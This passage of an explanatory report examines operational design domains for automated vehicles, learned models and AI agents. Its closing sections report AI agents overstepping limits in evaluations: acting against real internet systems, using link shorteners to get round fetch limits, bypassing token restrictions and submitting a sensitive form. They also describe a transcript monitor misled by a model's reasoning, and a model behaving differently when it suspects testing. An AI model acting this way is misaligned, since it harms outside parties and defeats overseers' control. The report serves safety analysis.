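The first term covers clear weather without an alarm, and the second covers undetected snow. But the system also spends 2.93% of its time in the fallback. If the fallback causes more than about one accident per 31,000 hours spent in it, the monitor makes the system less safe. The fallback has to be about three times safer than carrying on through the snow, because it is actually snowing for only about a third of the time the alarm is on. A lorry that leaves at the next exit would probably meet this requirement, but one that stops in a motorway lane might not.

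### How a monitor should affect the tier

If a developer gets a lower tier by excluding snow from the system's domain, that tier depends on the monitor that detects snow, so the authority should treat the monitor as part of the case for the tier. The authority should ask for measured rates of detection and false alarms, the delay before an alarm, and the success rate of the fallback. It should ask for separate figures for each important kind of departure from the domain, since a monitor that works in fog may fail in frosted blur.

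A modest claim about detection requires few tests. By the failure-free rule, detecting all of 29 independent departures from the domain supports a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence, and detecting all of 299 supports a rate above 99%. The test departures have to resemble those in service, so 299 simulated snowfalls from the same template would be much weaker evidence.

The credit should also reflect the risk that remains. In the snow example, a monitor with 95% detection and a perfectly safe fallback makes failures about 7.5 times rarer. If each tier stood for a tenfold difference, as SAILs roughly do, that would not quite justify moving down one tier. With a risky fallback, no detection rate would justify moving down.

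The monitor should meet the standard of the tier that would apply to the system without it. Otherwise a developer could avoid strong evidence for the main system by adding a monitor with weak evidence. A geofence can meet this standard more easily than a camera that recognizes snow, so developers have a good reason to choose ODD limits that simple sensors can check. If a system can't reliably detect a limit, and its operator can't enforce the limit from outside, the authority should set the tier as if the limit did not exist.

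## Why a learned model can fail inside its stated domain

Tests and monitors mostly depend on the attributes that engineers thought to include in the ODD, such as road type, rain and time of day. Engineers choose these attributes because they matter to people. A learned component responds to patterns in arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may be quite different from those the ODD describes.

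### The stated domain and the effective one

A stated range works well for most physical parts because engineers know how a part behaves between the conditions they have tested. A pump that works at 10 °C and at 30 °C will almost certainly work at 20 °C, and a thermometer shows when the temperature leaves that range. Ryan and McDermid add that human operators understand the environment much as the designers do, so they can notice a change and act on it. In their view, machine learning has neither advantage, because a model doesn't understand its surroundings and its performance is very uncertain even in the conditions its developers designed it for.

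Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLO v5 classified as a bus. A painted wall on a dry day is inside almost any urban ODD, and nobody writing an ODD would think to list murals. Mistaking a mural for a bus might only make a shuttle brake unnecessarily. They also cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The vehicle's software kept changing its classification of her, lost track of her path each time and didn't warn the distracted safety driver.

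The misread mural is a single anecdote from a short position paper that contains no measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on that detector. Better training data and a more detailed ODD will remove some mistakes, or "plug a few more holes", as Ryan and McDermid put it. The developer still has no list of the mistakes that remain, and may be more confident than before.

### What an average can hide

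Suppose the campus shuttle has to miss no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 in the cell "dry, daylight, pedestrian ahead". One pedestrian in 1,000 is wheeling a bicycle loaded with bags, and the detector misses half of these people. It misses one in 10,000 of everyone else. The average for the cell is

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,700, so the cell passes. The people with loaded bicycles make up a thousandth of the encounters and five-sixths of the misses.

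In general, if a cell has an average failure rate *F* and a subgroup makes up a share *w* of it, all that follows for the subgroup is

failure rate in the subgroup ≤ F ÷ w

When *w* is no larger than *F*, this limit is 100% or more, and the average gives no information about the subgroup. Testing doesn't help much either. A run of 3,000 tests without a miss would normally support the claim of a one-in-1,000 miss rate, and this detector has about a one-in-six chance of completing such a run.

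Ten tests with loaded bicycles would almost certainly reveal the fault, but somebody has to think to request them. Wiesbrock's proposal to apply the limit to each group separately has the same weakness, because it works only for groups that somebody has labelled.

The average miss rate can also change while every ODD attribute stays the same. If a bicycle workshop opens on the campus and the share of loaded bicycles rises to one in 50, the cell's miss rate rises to about 1%, 17 times the old figure. Dietterich (2025) warns that a model's error can be arbitrarily large if most of the conditions it meets in service were poorly covered by the training data.

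### Reliance on incidental cues

Training favours any pattern that helps a model predict its data, whether the pattern is causally linked to the answer or only tends to occur alongside it. A detector that learned on one campus to recognize cyclists partly by their helmets would do worse on another where few cyclists wear them, even if the two campuses had identical ODDs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a broad early study of why models fail in use, demonstrates this problem with genetic data. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use either a variant that affects a trait or one that merely accompanies it. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of such variants, and trained them on a mostly British population. The predictors performed about equally well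 on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A predictor's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in the other group, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These were simple linear models, so the problem doesn't require a large neural network.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognize frost in photographs of Mars. For each network, they counted the images whose classification provably stays the same under tiny changes to the pixels. A network's count on one set of 50 images was a poor guide to its count on another 50, with a correlation as low as 0.31. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation was at least 0.97. Le and Cao doubt that networks whose robustness depends so much on chance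 have learned the underlying structure of the task. But ten networks and 50 images give only a rough estimate of the correlation, and the experiment doesn't identify which cues the networks used.

### Models that test alike and behave differently

Training data often fit many models equally well, and the training process picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. The 2020 study calls this underspecification and illustrates it with an epidemic. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a rate of

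β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, it is also 0.2. Early case numbers can't distinguish the two, yet the first epidemic would peak with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. The same researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but that score didn't show how well each would classify altered images.

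The problem persists in recent work. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines it in medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a research competition entry, reports two training runs that had the same error score of 0.039 but disagreed on 17 of the 1,000 test items. Similarly, one shuttle detector might miss cyclists that another detects, even if their test reports look the same.

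### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A classifier *f* is robust at an image *x* if no such alteration exists within a limit ε:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

The 2020 study analysed a simple network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could triple its error. The same shift barely affected another network with the same test performance.

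Le and Cao measured robustness using software that tries to prove the condition above. Their ten digit-reading networks averaged 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points between networks. With ε at 0.007, the software proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Raising ε from 0.006 to 0.008 cut the average from 81.6% to 22.3%. The software had at most five minutes per image and may have run out of time on some, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful alteration exists.

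An altered image is difficult to exclude with an ODD because it shows the same object in the same light and weather as the original. No attribute has changed, so the input remains in the same cell. Deliberate attacks may be rare on a campus, but Le and Cao note that sensor noise can also perturb an input.

### Changes after retraining

Retraining a model gives it a new effective domain, even if the ODD and the test score stay the same. Le and Cao describe a 2023 study by Jordan in which networks that did better than others on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%. Retraining several times and keeping the model with the best score may therefore help very little.

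Over twelve runs of the 2026 competition entry, the model got 92.0% of the test items right every time and 1.8% wrong every time. The other 6.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, which *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* attributes to the seed. The runs also used different amounts of training data, but that made no clear difference. With three new seeds, the error score averaged about 0.040 at every training set size. In the version the team submitted, the score had fallen from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, which looked like a benefit of more data. A shuttle developer who added footage of cyclists in low sun could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the footage, and report that the new data had fixed the problem.

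### Three kinds of failure in robotaxi records

Much of the public evidence on how these systems fail in service comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to NHTSA, its vehicles had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and were driving about two million more each week. Tsipursky (2026), in the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. But he notes that crash statistics leave out other hazards, such as driving past a school bus.

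Waymo's problem with school buses was a failure inside the ODD. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights drove on before the lights went off. The software included a feature for not obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it then sometimes treated the waiting vehicle as blocking the bus and needing to move.

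The buses were on ordinary roads, and Waymo had designed the software to stop for them, so a monitor that compared the weather and location with the ODD would have detected no problem. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The case is also the clearest public example of behaviour that changed after an update, although the new prediction method may not have involved retraining a network.

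Closed freeway lanes are a better example of an **undetected departure**, since a lane with construction workers in it is outside any sensible ODD for normal driving. In April 2026, six vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognizing them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the May events to the vehicles failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better detection alone would not have stopped a vehicle that detected the cones but gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

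The December 2025 blackout in San Francisco seems to have involved a condition missing from Waymo's ODD. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation that this is the safest choice. When nearly a third of the city lost power, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

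Waymo had planned for dark signals, but it apparently set no limit on how many could be dark at once. Lists like the ISO taxonomy describe what is around one vehicle, so they leave out such totals and are a poor way to find problems that affect a whole fleet. A map would not have revealed the gap either. California had approved a wider ODD a month earlier, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* describes the change largely in terms of new areas, including San Diego and Sacramento.

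### Probing the model to map its effective domain

Ryan and McDermid want developers to spend less effort refining the ODD and more finding out what the model actually responds to. Developers would still use a human-written ODD to design the model. They would then examine the trained model, look for gaps between the ODD and what the model responds to, and assess how dangerous each gap is. If a gap mattered, they would first consider a safeguard elsewhere in the system, such as a better monitor, and retrain only if the risk were severe and no other measure worked better.

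This order of work is sensible because retraining may create new gaps while closing old ones. The hard part is translating the model's internal patterns into conditions that a safety engineer can use. A shuttle operator can do little with "The detector fails when these 40 internal values are high" unless somebody can connect those values with glare or loaded bicycles. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

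Testing may also miss failures because there are so many possible inputs. Random probing can need millions of inputs to find a rare failure, just as failure-free testing can take millions of hours, and someone must then notice the failure. A directed search needs fewer inputs but covers only the kinds of failure it looks for. Proofs avoid sampling, but those by Le and Cao each cover only tiny changes to a single 784-pixel image, and a one-megapixel camera image has nearly 1,300 times as many pixels. Probing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is not certain for language models.

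A partial map of the model's failures could still be useful. If probing reveals that a shuttle's detector often misses people with loaded bicycles, the developer can improve the tests by adding that subgroup, even if other gaps remain. The learned monitors of Torfah and colleagues apply a limited version of this idea by predicting trouble from the system's observed behaviour. An assessor should accept such a map as evidence of where the model fails, but not as evidence that it works everywhere else. After any retraining, the developer would need to redo at least part of the map.

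### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposed dividing an ODD into many small regions, or micro-ODDs, and proving safety separately in each. It applies the idea to a formula for safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving. For two cars at the same speed *v*, the distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v² ÷ 2B

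where ρ is the reaction time of the car behind, *a* is how hard it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the weakest braking it can count on, and *B* is the strongest braking of the car in front. At 25 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a car in front that can brake at up to 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity), the rear car needs 40.5 metres on a road where it can brake at 0.6 g or more. On ice that allows only 0.05 g, it needs 695.3 metres.

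A single operational design domain (ODD) that included ice would require a following distance of nearly 700 metres everywhere, which motorists would not tolerate in summer. With micro-ODDs, the car keeps that distance only when it may be on ice. Engineers also physically test the worst case in each micro-ODD. For states outside the ODD, they define defensive regions in which the vehicle usually stops.

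The proofs hold only if the car has selected the right micro-ODD. A car that mistakes ice for dry road leaves a gap of 40 metres when it needs 695. The 2019 paper acknowledges that using micro-ODDs might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argues that the uncertainty is easier to handle in its new form. A car can use prior knowledge to select a micro-ODD, for example by assuming ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather, or by slowing sharply when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow. The paper leaves a full mathematical treatment of these choices to future work. It also warns that separate micro-ODDs help only when the car can observe the difference between them or estimate it well.

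That condition limits micro-ODDs for learned perception. Suppose the shuttle's developer splits the pedestrian cell into ten equal parts by time of day. If people with loaded bicycles are spread evenly over the day, each part has the same misleading average as before, and the developer has ten times as many tests to run. If they all arrive in one part, when the campus market opens, they make up 1% of it. That part's miss rate is then about one in 200, five times the limit, and the fault becomes visible. Splitting exposes a hidden subgroup only when the boundaries happen to separate it from most other pedestrians. Micro-ODDs suit braking because engineers already know from physics that friction is the variable that matters, whereas for a learned detector most of the difficulty is in finding that variable.

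### Learning from operation

If developers can't foresee every failure, they can try to find failures early and respond quickly. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) describes safety as "continual redesign", in which the system detects anomalies, near misses and departures from its ODD, and engineers never treat the design as finished.

The school bus record partly supports this. Waymo's monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September 2025, engineers found the behaviour in October, and every affected vehicle had new software by 17 November. Few test programmes would have found the fault so soon, but the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

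The repair was less successful. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining further incidents with school buses in Austin, including two in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo completed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

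The freeway problem also returned. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the events in Phoenix and lifted the restrictions once it had made operational changes. It restricted freeway driving again after the May events and resumed on 25 June, while it was still installing new software. In November, three vehicles entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier fixes (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over entries into closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo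 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Learning from operation seems better for finding faults than for proving they are gone. Engineers can test a fix against the closures they know about, but the next closure will have different cones, signs and traffic. Because the vehicles run identical software, one gap can also affect many of them at once, as happened with the seven on 18 May. Members of the public bear the risk while the company learns, which may be acceptable when the first sign of a fault is a traffic citation, but not when it is likely to be a death. An authority that relies on operational learning should therefore require evidence that each fix works in new examples of the condition, and limit the size of the fleet until it has that evidence.

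### Whether a narrower domain always lowers risk

Narrowing the ODD is the usual response when a fix isn't ready. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to exclude more conditions that raised the risk of flooding on faster roads. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and vehicles driving into flooded areas. The first restriction evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because it depended on predicting where water would collect.

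Exclusions can also move risk elsewhere. Suppose a robotaxi crashes once per 2 million miles on freeways and once per 500,000 miles on city streets. A 10-mile freeway trip has a 5 in a million chance of a crash. If a freeway ban replaces it with a 12-mile trip through the city, the chance rises to 24 in a million, although crashes at city speeds tend to be less severe. If the passenger drives instead, a human driver at the insurers' average would have about three times as many police-reportable crashes as the robotaxi over the same distance. That average may not hold in the excluded conditions, where the robotaxi may perform worst.

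Narrowing the ODD does not fix a fault that doesn't depend on the excluded condition. For example, restricting Waymo's vehicles to dry roads would not have prevented them from passing school buses there. Narrowing the ODD can also make a safety case look stronger than it is, because testers can cover a small ODD more completely even though it still contains the hidden subgroup of cases where the model fails.

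Speed restrictions are more dependable because they reduce harm from failures nobody has identified. The 2019 paper on micro-ODDs suggests starting with a vehicle that stays below 20 km/h in many kinds of conditions, then allowing higher speeds in particular regions as engineers validate them.

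## Operating domains for language models and AI agents

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can limit its speed, its route and the weather it drives in. These limits don't apply to a language model, whose risk depends mainly on the task. The same model may write a birthday poem and summarise medical records on the same day. Proposals to give language models an ODD therefore describe the use, the people involved and, for agents, what the model may do without asking for approval.

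### One assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early proposal to extend the ODD from automated driving to AI in general. Heidy Khlaaf was then at the security company Trail of Bits. The paper dates from March 2023, when GPT-3 was still a standard example of a general-purpose model, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

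Khlaaf criticizes most audits of algorithms for examining a system's general properties and ignoring where it will operate. A general-purpose model has so many possible applications that nobody can assess its risks this way. She contrasts this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even when the model is the same.

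The ODD for such an assessment has five categories.

| Category | What assessors consider | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Health, law, journalism |
| Users | Everyone with a role, including the people the data describe | Patient, data labeller, human reviewer |
| Vector | Where harm can enter | Training data, a sensor, source code, an interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups on whom the harm may fall | Age, disability, language, race |
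| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Data, computing power, staff, money |

The second category divides the "human in the loop" into nine roles, because a reviewer who corrects errors makes a system safer than one who is there to take the blame does.

Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain (ODD) is looser than the one in SAE J3016. A shuttle's ODD can set a limit on rain, so an assessor can tell whether the shuttle is operating within it. Khlaaf's categories, such as "race" and "source code", set no such limits and serve mainly as a checklist for finding hazards. An assessor who wants a domain that a monitor could enforce has to add limits, such as which patients a medical tool may serve.

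### From the domain to a risk index

For each hazard, assessors fill in a row with its source, the event that triggers it, one entry for each ODD category and the possible effects. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the source is a skin cancer classifier's training data, which represent some groups poorly, and the trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin. The ODD entries are human health, end user, training data, race and data, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer.

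The assessors then give the hazard a risk index that combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The skin cancer hazard gets 2B (critical and probable). They then propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, and recalculate the index. They repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

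Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category and subcategory and how they interact. Her lists contain about 16 user roles, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives more than 36,000 combinations for a single application, more than any team will discuss. Working through pairs of factors, as software testers do, would cut the list to about 1,260 but would miss hazards that need three or more factors.

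The larger gap is in the likelihood rating, which is the letter in a risk index such as 2B. Khlaaf puts estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can look up how often a valve sticks, but no such table exists for language models. Until someone measures a model's failure rate in its intended use, the choice between 2B and 2D is a matter of opinion, and so is any tier that depends on it.

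### A clinic with two uses for one model

Suppose a hospital clinic uses one language model for two jobs. It drafts letters to family doctors, which a clinician reads and signs, and it sends patients medication instructions that nobody checks first. The table gives a hypothetical ODD for each use and marks the differences that would justify a higher assurance tier.

| | Clinic letters | Medication instructions | Reason for a higher tier? |
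|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinicians write and receive them | Patients read them at home | Yes, patients are less likely to notice a wrong dose |
| Tools | Record search, text editor | Record search, text messaging | Only because of what messaging permits |
| Permissions | Read records, save a draft | Read records, send a message | Yes, nobody can unsend a message that a patient has acted on |
| Data | Records of adult patients | The same | No |
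| Human checks | A clinician reads every letter | None before sending | Yes, this is the main difference |

Suppose a clinic uses a model to write 20,000 letters and 20,000 messages to patients a year, and the model gives a dangerously wrong dose in one text out of 2,000. It then makes ten such errors a year in letters and ten in messages. If clinicians catch 95% of the errors in letters and no one checks the messages, the clinic sends out a wrong dose in a letter once every two years on average, compared with ten times a year in messages.

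With the same numbers, the risk index depends on whether errors are counted per message or per year. In one illustration, Khlaaf defines "occasional" as a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10, or as something that "will occur several times". A rate of one in 2,000 messages is too low for that range, but ten wrong doses a year fit the second definition. Assessors have to choose the unit before they choose the letter, or a busy clinic will get the same index as a tiny one.

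No regulator has set such tiers, but as an illustration, the letters could be in Tier 2 and the messages in Tier 3. Suppose that for both, fewer than one in 10,000 texts may reach someone outside the clinic with a dangerous error. By the failure-free rule, the messages need about 30,000 test cases without an error. The letters need only 1,500, because a reviewer catches 95% of errors and the model can therefore make 20 times as many. The clinic might be allowed to run the Tier 2 tests itself, while an independent assessor would be brought in for Tier 3.

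The lower tier then depends on the reviewer, much as a drone's lower SAIL can depend on its parachute. A clinician who skims 80 letters at the end of a shift might catch only 60% of the errors, and four a year would get through. The clinic should therefore test the reviewers too, for example by planting wrong doses in drafts. If they catch 59 out of 59, that supports a detection rate above 95%. (Somebody should take the planted errors out again.)

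The mitigation loop offers other ways to deal with the messages. Ordinary software could copy the dose from the prescription and let the model write only the surrounding text, or it could compare the dose in the model's message with the prescription and block the message if they differ. A check that catches 99% of wrong doses would reduce ten errors a year to one every ten years. It would not catch a message that gives the right dose but omits the instruction to stop taking another drug.

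Model providers already apply a form of use-based tiering by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the latest version clarifies these requirements in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for physical actions that Anthropic's Claude models take autonomously.

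### Conditions and competencies under the EU AI Act

An ODD states the conditions of use but not what the system must do in them. Engineers who test automated vehicles therefore pair it with behavioural competencies, actions the vehicle must be able to perform within its ODD, such as giving way to a pedestrian on a crossing. For the clinic's messages, these might include copying the dose exactly, sending nothing when the record contains two conflicting doses, and passing the case to a pharmacist when a patient reports a reaction.

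The EU AI Act requires neither an ODD nor a list of competencies, but both help a provider meet its duties. The medication tool would probably be high-risk, since it would probably count as medical software that needs outside assessment. A tool that only tidies up a clinician's dictation probably would not be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, and test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. They must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it.

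An ODD helps most with the data and the instructions for use, because it makes the Act's "intended purpose" specific. A purpose such as "informs patients about medication" could cover a newborn on a heart drug, while an ODD can restrict the tool to adults on repeat prescriptions. Competencies help more with the tests and human oversight. A provider can count how often the tool refuses to send a message about conflicting doses, and an assessor can check a requirement such as "refuses and tells the pharmacist".

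For language models, competencies seem more useful than the operational design domain (ODD). Patients' messages don't divide neatly into bands the way rainfall does, but a tester who can't list every input can still test whether a behaviour holds across many of them. A competency still needs conditions, because a model that copies doses perfectly for one tablet a day may fail on a steroid course that tapers over three weeks. A list of competencies, like an ODD, can also leave out something that matters.

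### A formal domain for agents

An agent plans with a language model and then acts through software tools or a robot, so its circumstances can change between the plan and the action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes three successive checks, the second of which includes an ODD.

In their example, a caregiver asks a care home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

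1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before anyone consults a sensor. It rejects a plan that enters rooms during rest hours.
2. The operational layer looks at the state of the world. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD, provided the robot drives slowly.
3. The functional layer controls the movements while they happen.

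The first layer could not have blocked Room 15, because neither the request nor the rules indicated that the room was closed. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single check can certify all three kinds of safety, because each kind depends on information that first becomes available at a different stage.

They define the ODD as a certified subset of the possible states of the world:

W_ODD ⊆ W

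A state belongs to the operating domain only if it is acceptable in five respects. The first three come from earlier work on ODDs, and Bensalem and colleagues added the last two for agents that work inside institutions. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the clinic's messaging tool.

| Dimension | What it covers | For the clinic's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, movement | Hardly relevant |
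| Perceptual | Available sensors, visibility | The record system is online and up to date |
| Contextual | Time, occupancy, access restrictions | A pharmacist is on duty |
| Governance | Authorisation, policy zones | A clinician has signed the prescription |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | The phone number belongs to the patient alone |

Inside the ODD, an agent's freedom can still vary. The layer estimates the current state, written ŵ, and sets an "autonomy envelope":

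E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

*L* is the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. The clinic might allow 50 messages between checks during the day and remove the sending tool at night, so the model can only write drafts. These terms improve on a plain list of conditions because they let an agent lose permissions one at a time, where a vehicle would have to stop.

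Each layer has a probabilistic contract of the kind Vin and colleagues use for components, and the guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. The chance that all three hold is therefore

P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where *U*, *O* and *F* are the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. If an assessor knows only the three separate probabilities, the total is still at least

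p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

At 99% for each layer, the bound is 97%, which leaves up to three tasks in 100 without a guarantee. At 60% for each, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The contracts also need things that agent developers cannot easily supply. The request must come from somebody with the authority to make it. The rules must be in a form that software can check, and Bensalem and colleagues describe translating informal intentions and policies into such a form as an unsolved problem. The estimate ŵ must also be accurate. The layer always gives the same yes or no for the same estimate, which makes it easy to audit, but a wrong estimate then produces the wrong answer every time. Bensalem and colleagues also list as open problems how to estimate the probabilities from runs whose steps depend on one another, how to keep the contracts valid as conditions drift, and how to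 extend them to several agents.

"Structurally required" is a strong claim to make without an experiment. It is also partly true by definition, because if one program ran all three checks at the right moments, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three stages inside a single component. They cite a benchmark of 16 agents in which none scored above 60% for safety, and the score for safe behaviour (30.4%) was much lower than for safe content (68.4%). They acknowledge that such results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. These objections don't undermine the practical advice that somebody has to check the state of the world separately from the plan, just before the agent acts.

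### The incidents of 2026

That check was missing in a series of cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems on the internet. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

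A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. Anthropic counted seven runs across four models, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. None of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope.

Each of these tests was outside its operational design domain from the start, and nothing compared the real network with the assumed one. The models had evidence of the mismatch but used it badly. One correctly identified a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Another investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued for hours despite strong evidence that it was not.

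The fallback also had a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then entered outside systems. A shuttle that can't find anywhere to stop is in a similar position, but its designers would have had to explain this situation in the safety case.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for outside testers that amount to an ODD with a monitor. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Before each evaluation, testers should verify the isolation and confirm that the task has a solution. A monitor given the scope should end any run that violates it. Limits should also be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if a misconfiguration makes such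 a claim false.

A monitor has to measure operating conditions directly instead of relying on the model's account of them. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real stakes. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The model's reasoning would have had less effect on a log of network connections.

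A separate incident shows that a correct network setting is not enough. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs. The task was the same for every model, so the difference was mostly due to the models. An operating domain defined only as "internet access permitted" would have classified these actions as normal operation, so it also needed to limit whose systems the agent could act on.

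Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A list of forbidden actions could fail to prevent this. If an operator forbids an agent to buy anything, delete anything or send email, the agent is still allowed to submit forms, even though a form can do all three. A permissive ODD has this weakness because it allows whatever it doesn't mention. A restrictive ODD, such as "read pages on these five sites", would exclude submitting forms even if nobody had thought of them.

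Restrictive lists also need enforcement. In other cases from the same account, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Software may not enforce a limit exactly as written, and an agent that tries many routes to its goal is likely to find the gap. Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) states that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

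Behavioural competencies would have helped here more than a longer list of conditions. The missing one was giving up when the permitted actions can't complete the task. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one, and it also trains models on impossible tasks that reward only an honest admission of failure. In September it said that removing such training from Mythos 5 had been a mistake.

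### When a model infers that someone is testing it

Cutting off internet access makes a test of a language model safer but less like real use, and the model may notice. A wet road gives a shuttle much the same friction on a test track as on the campus, but a language model can behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. No ODD lists this inference as an operating condition, and no sensor measures it.

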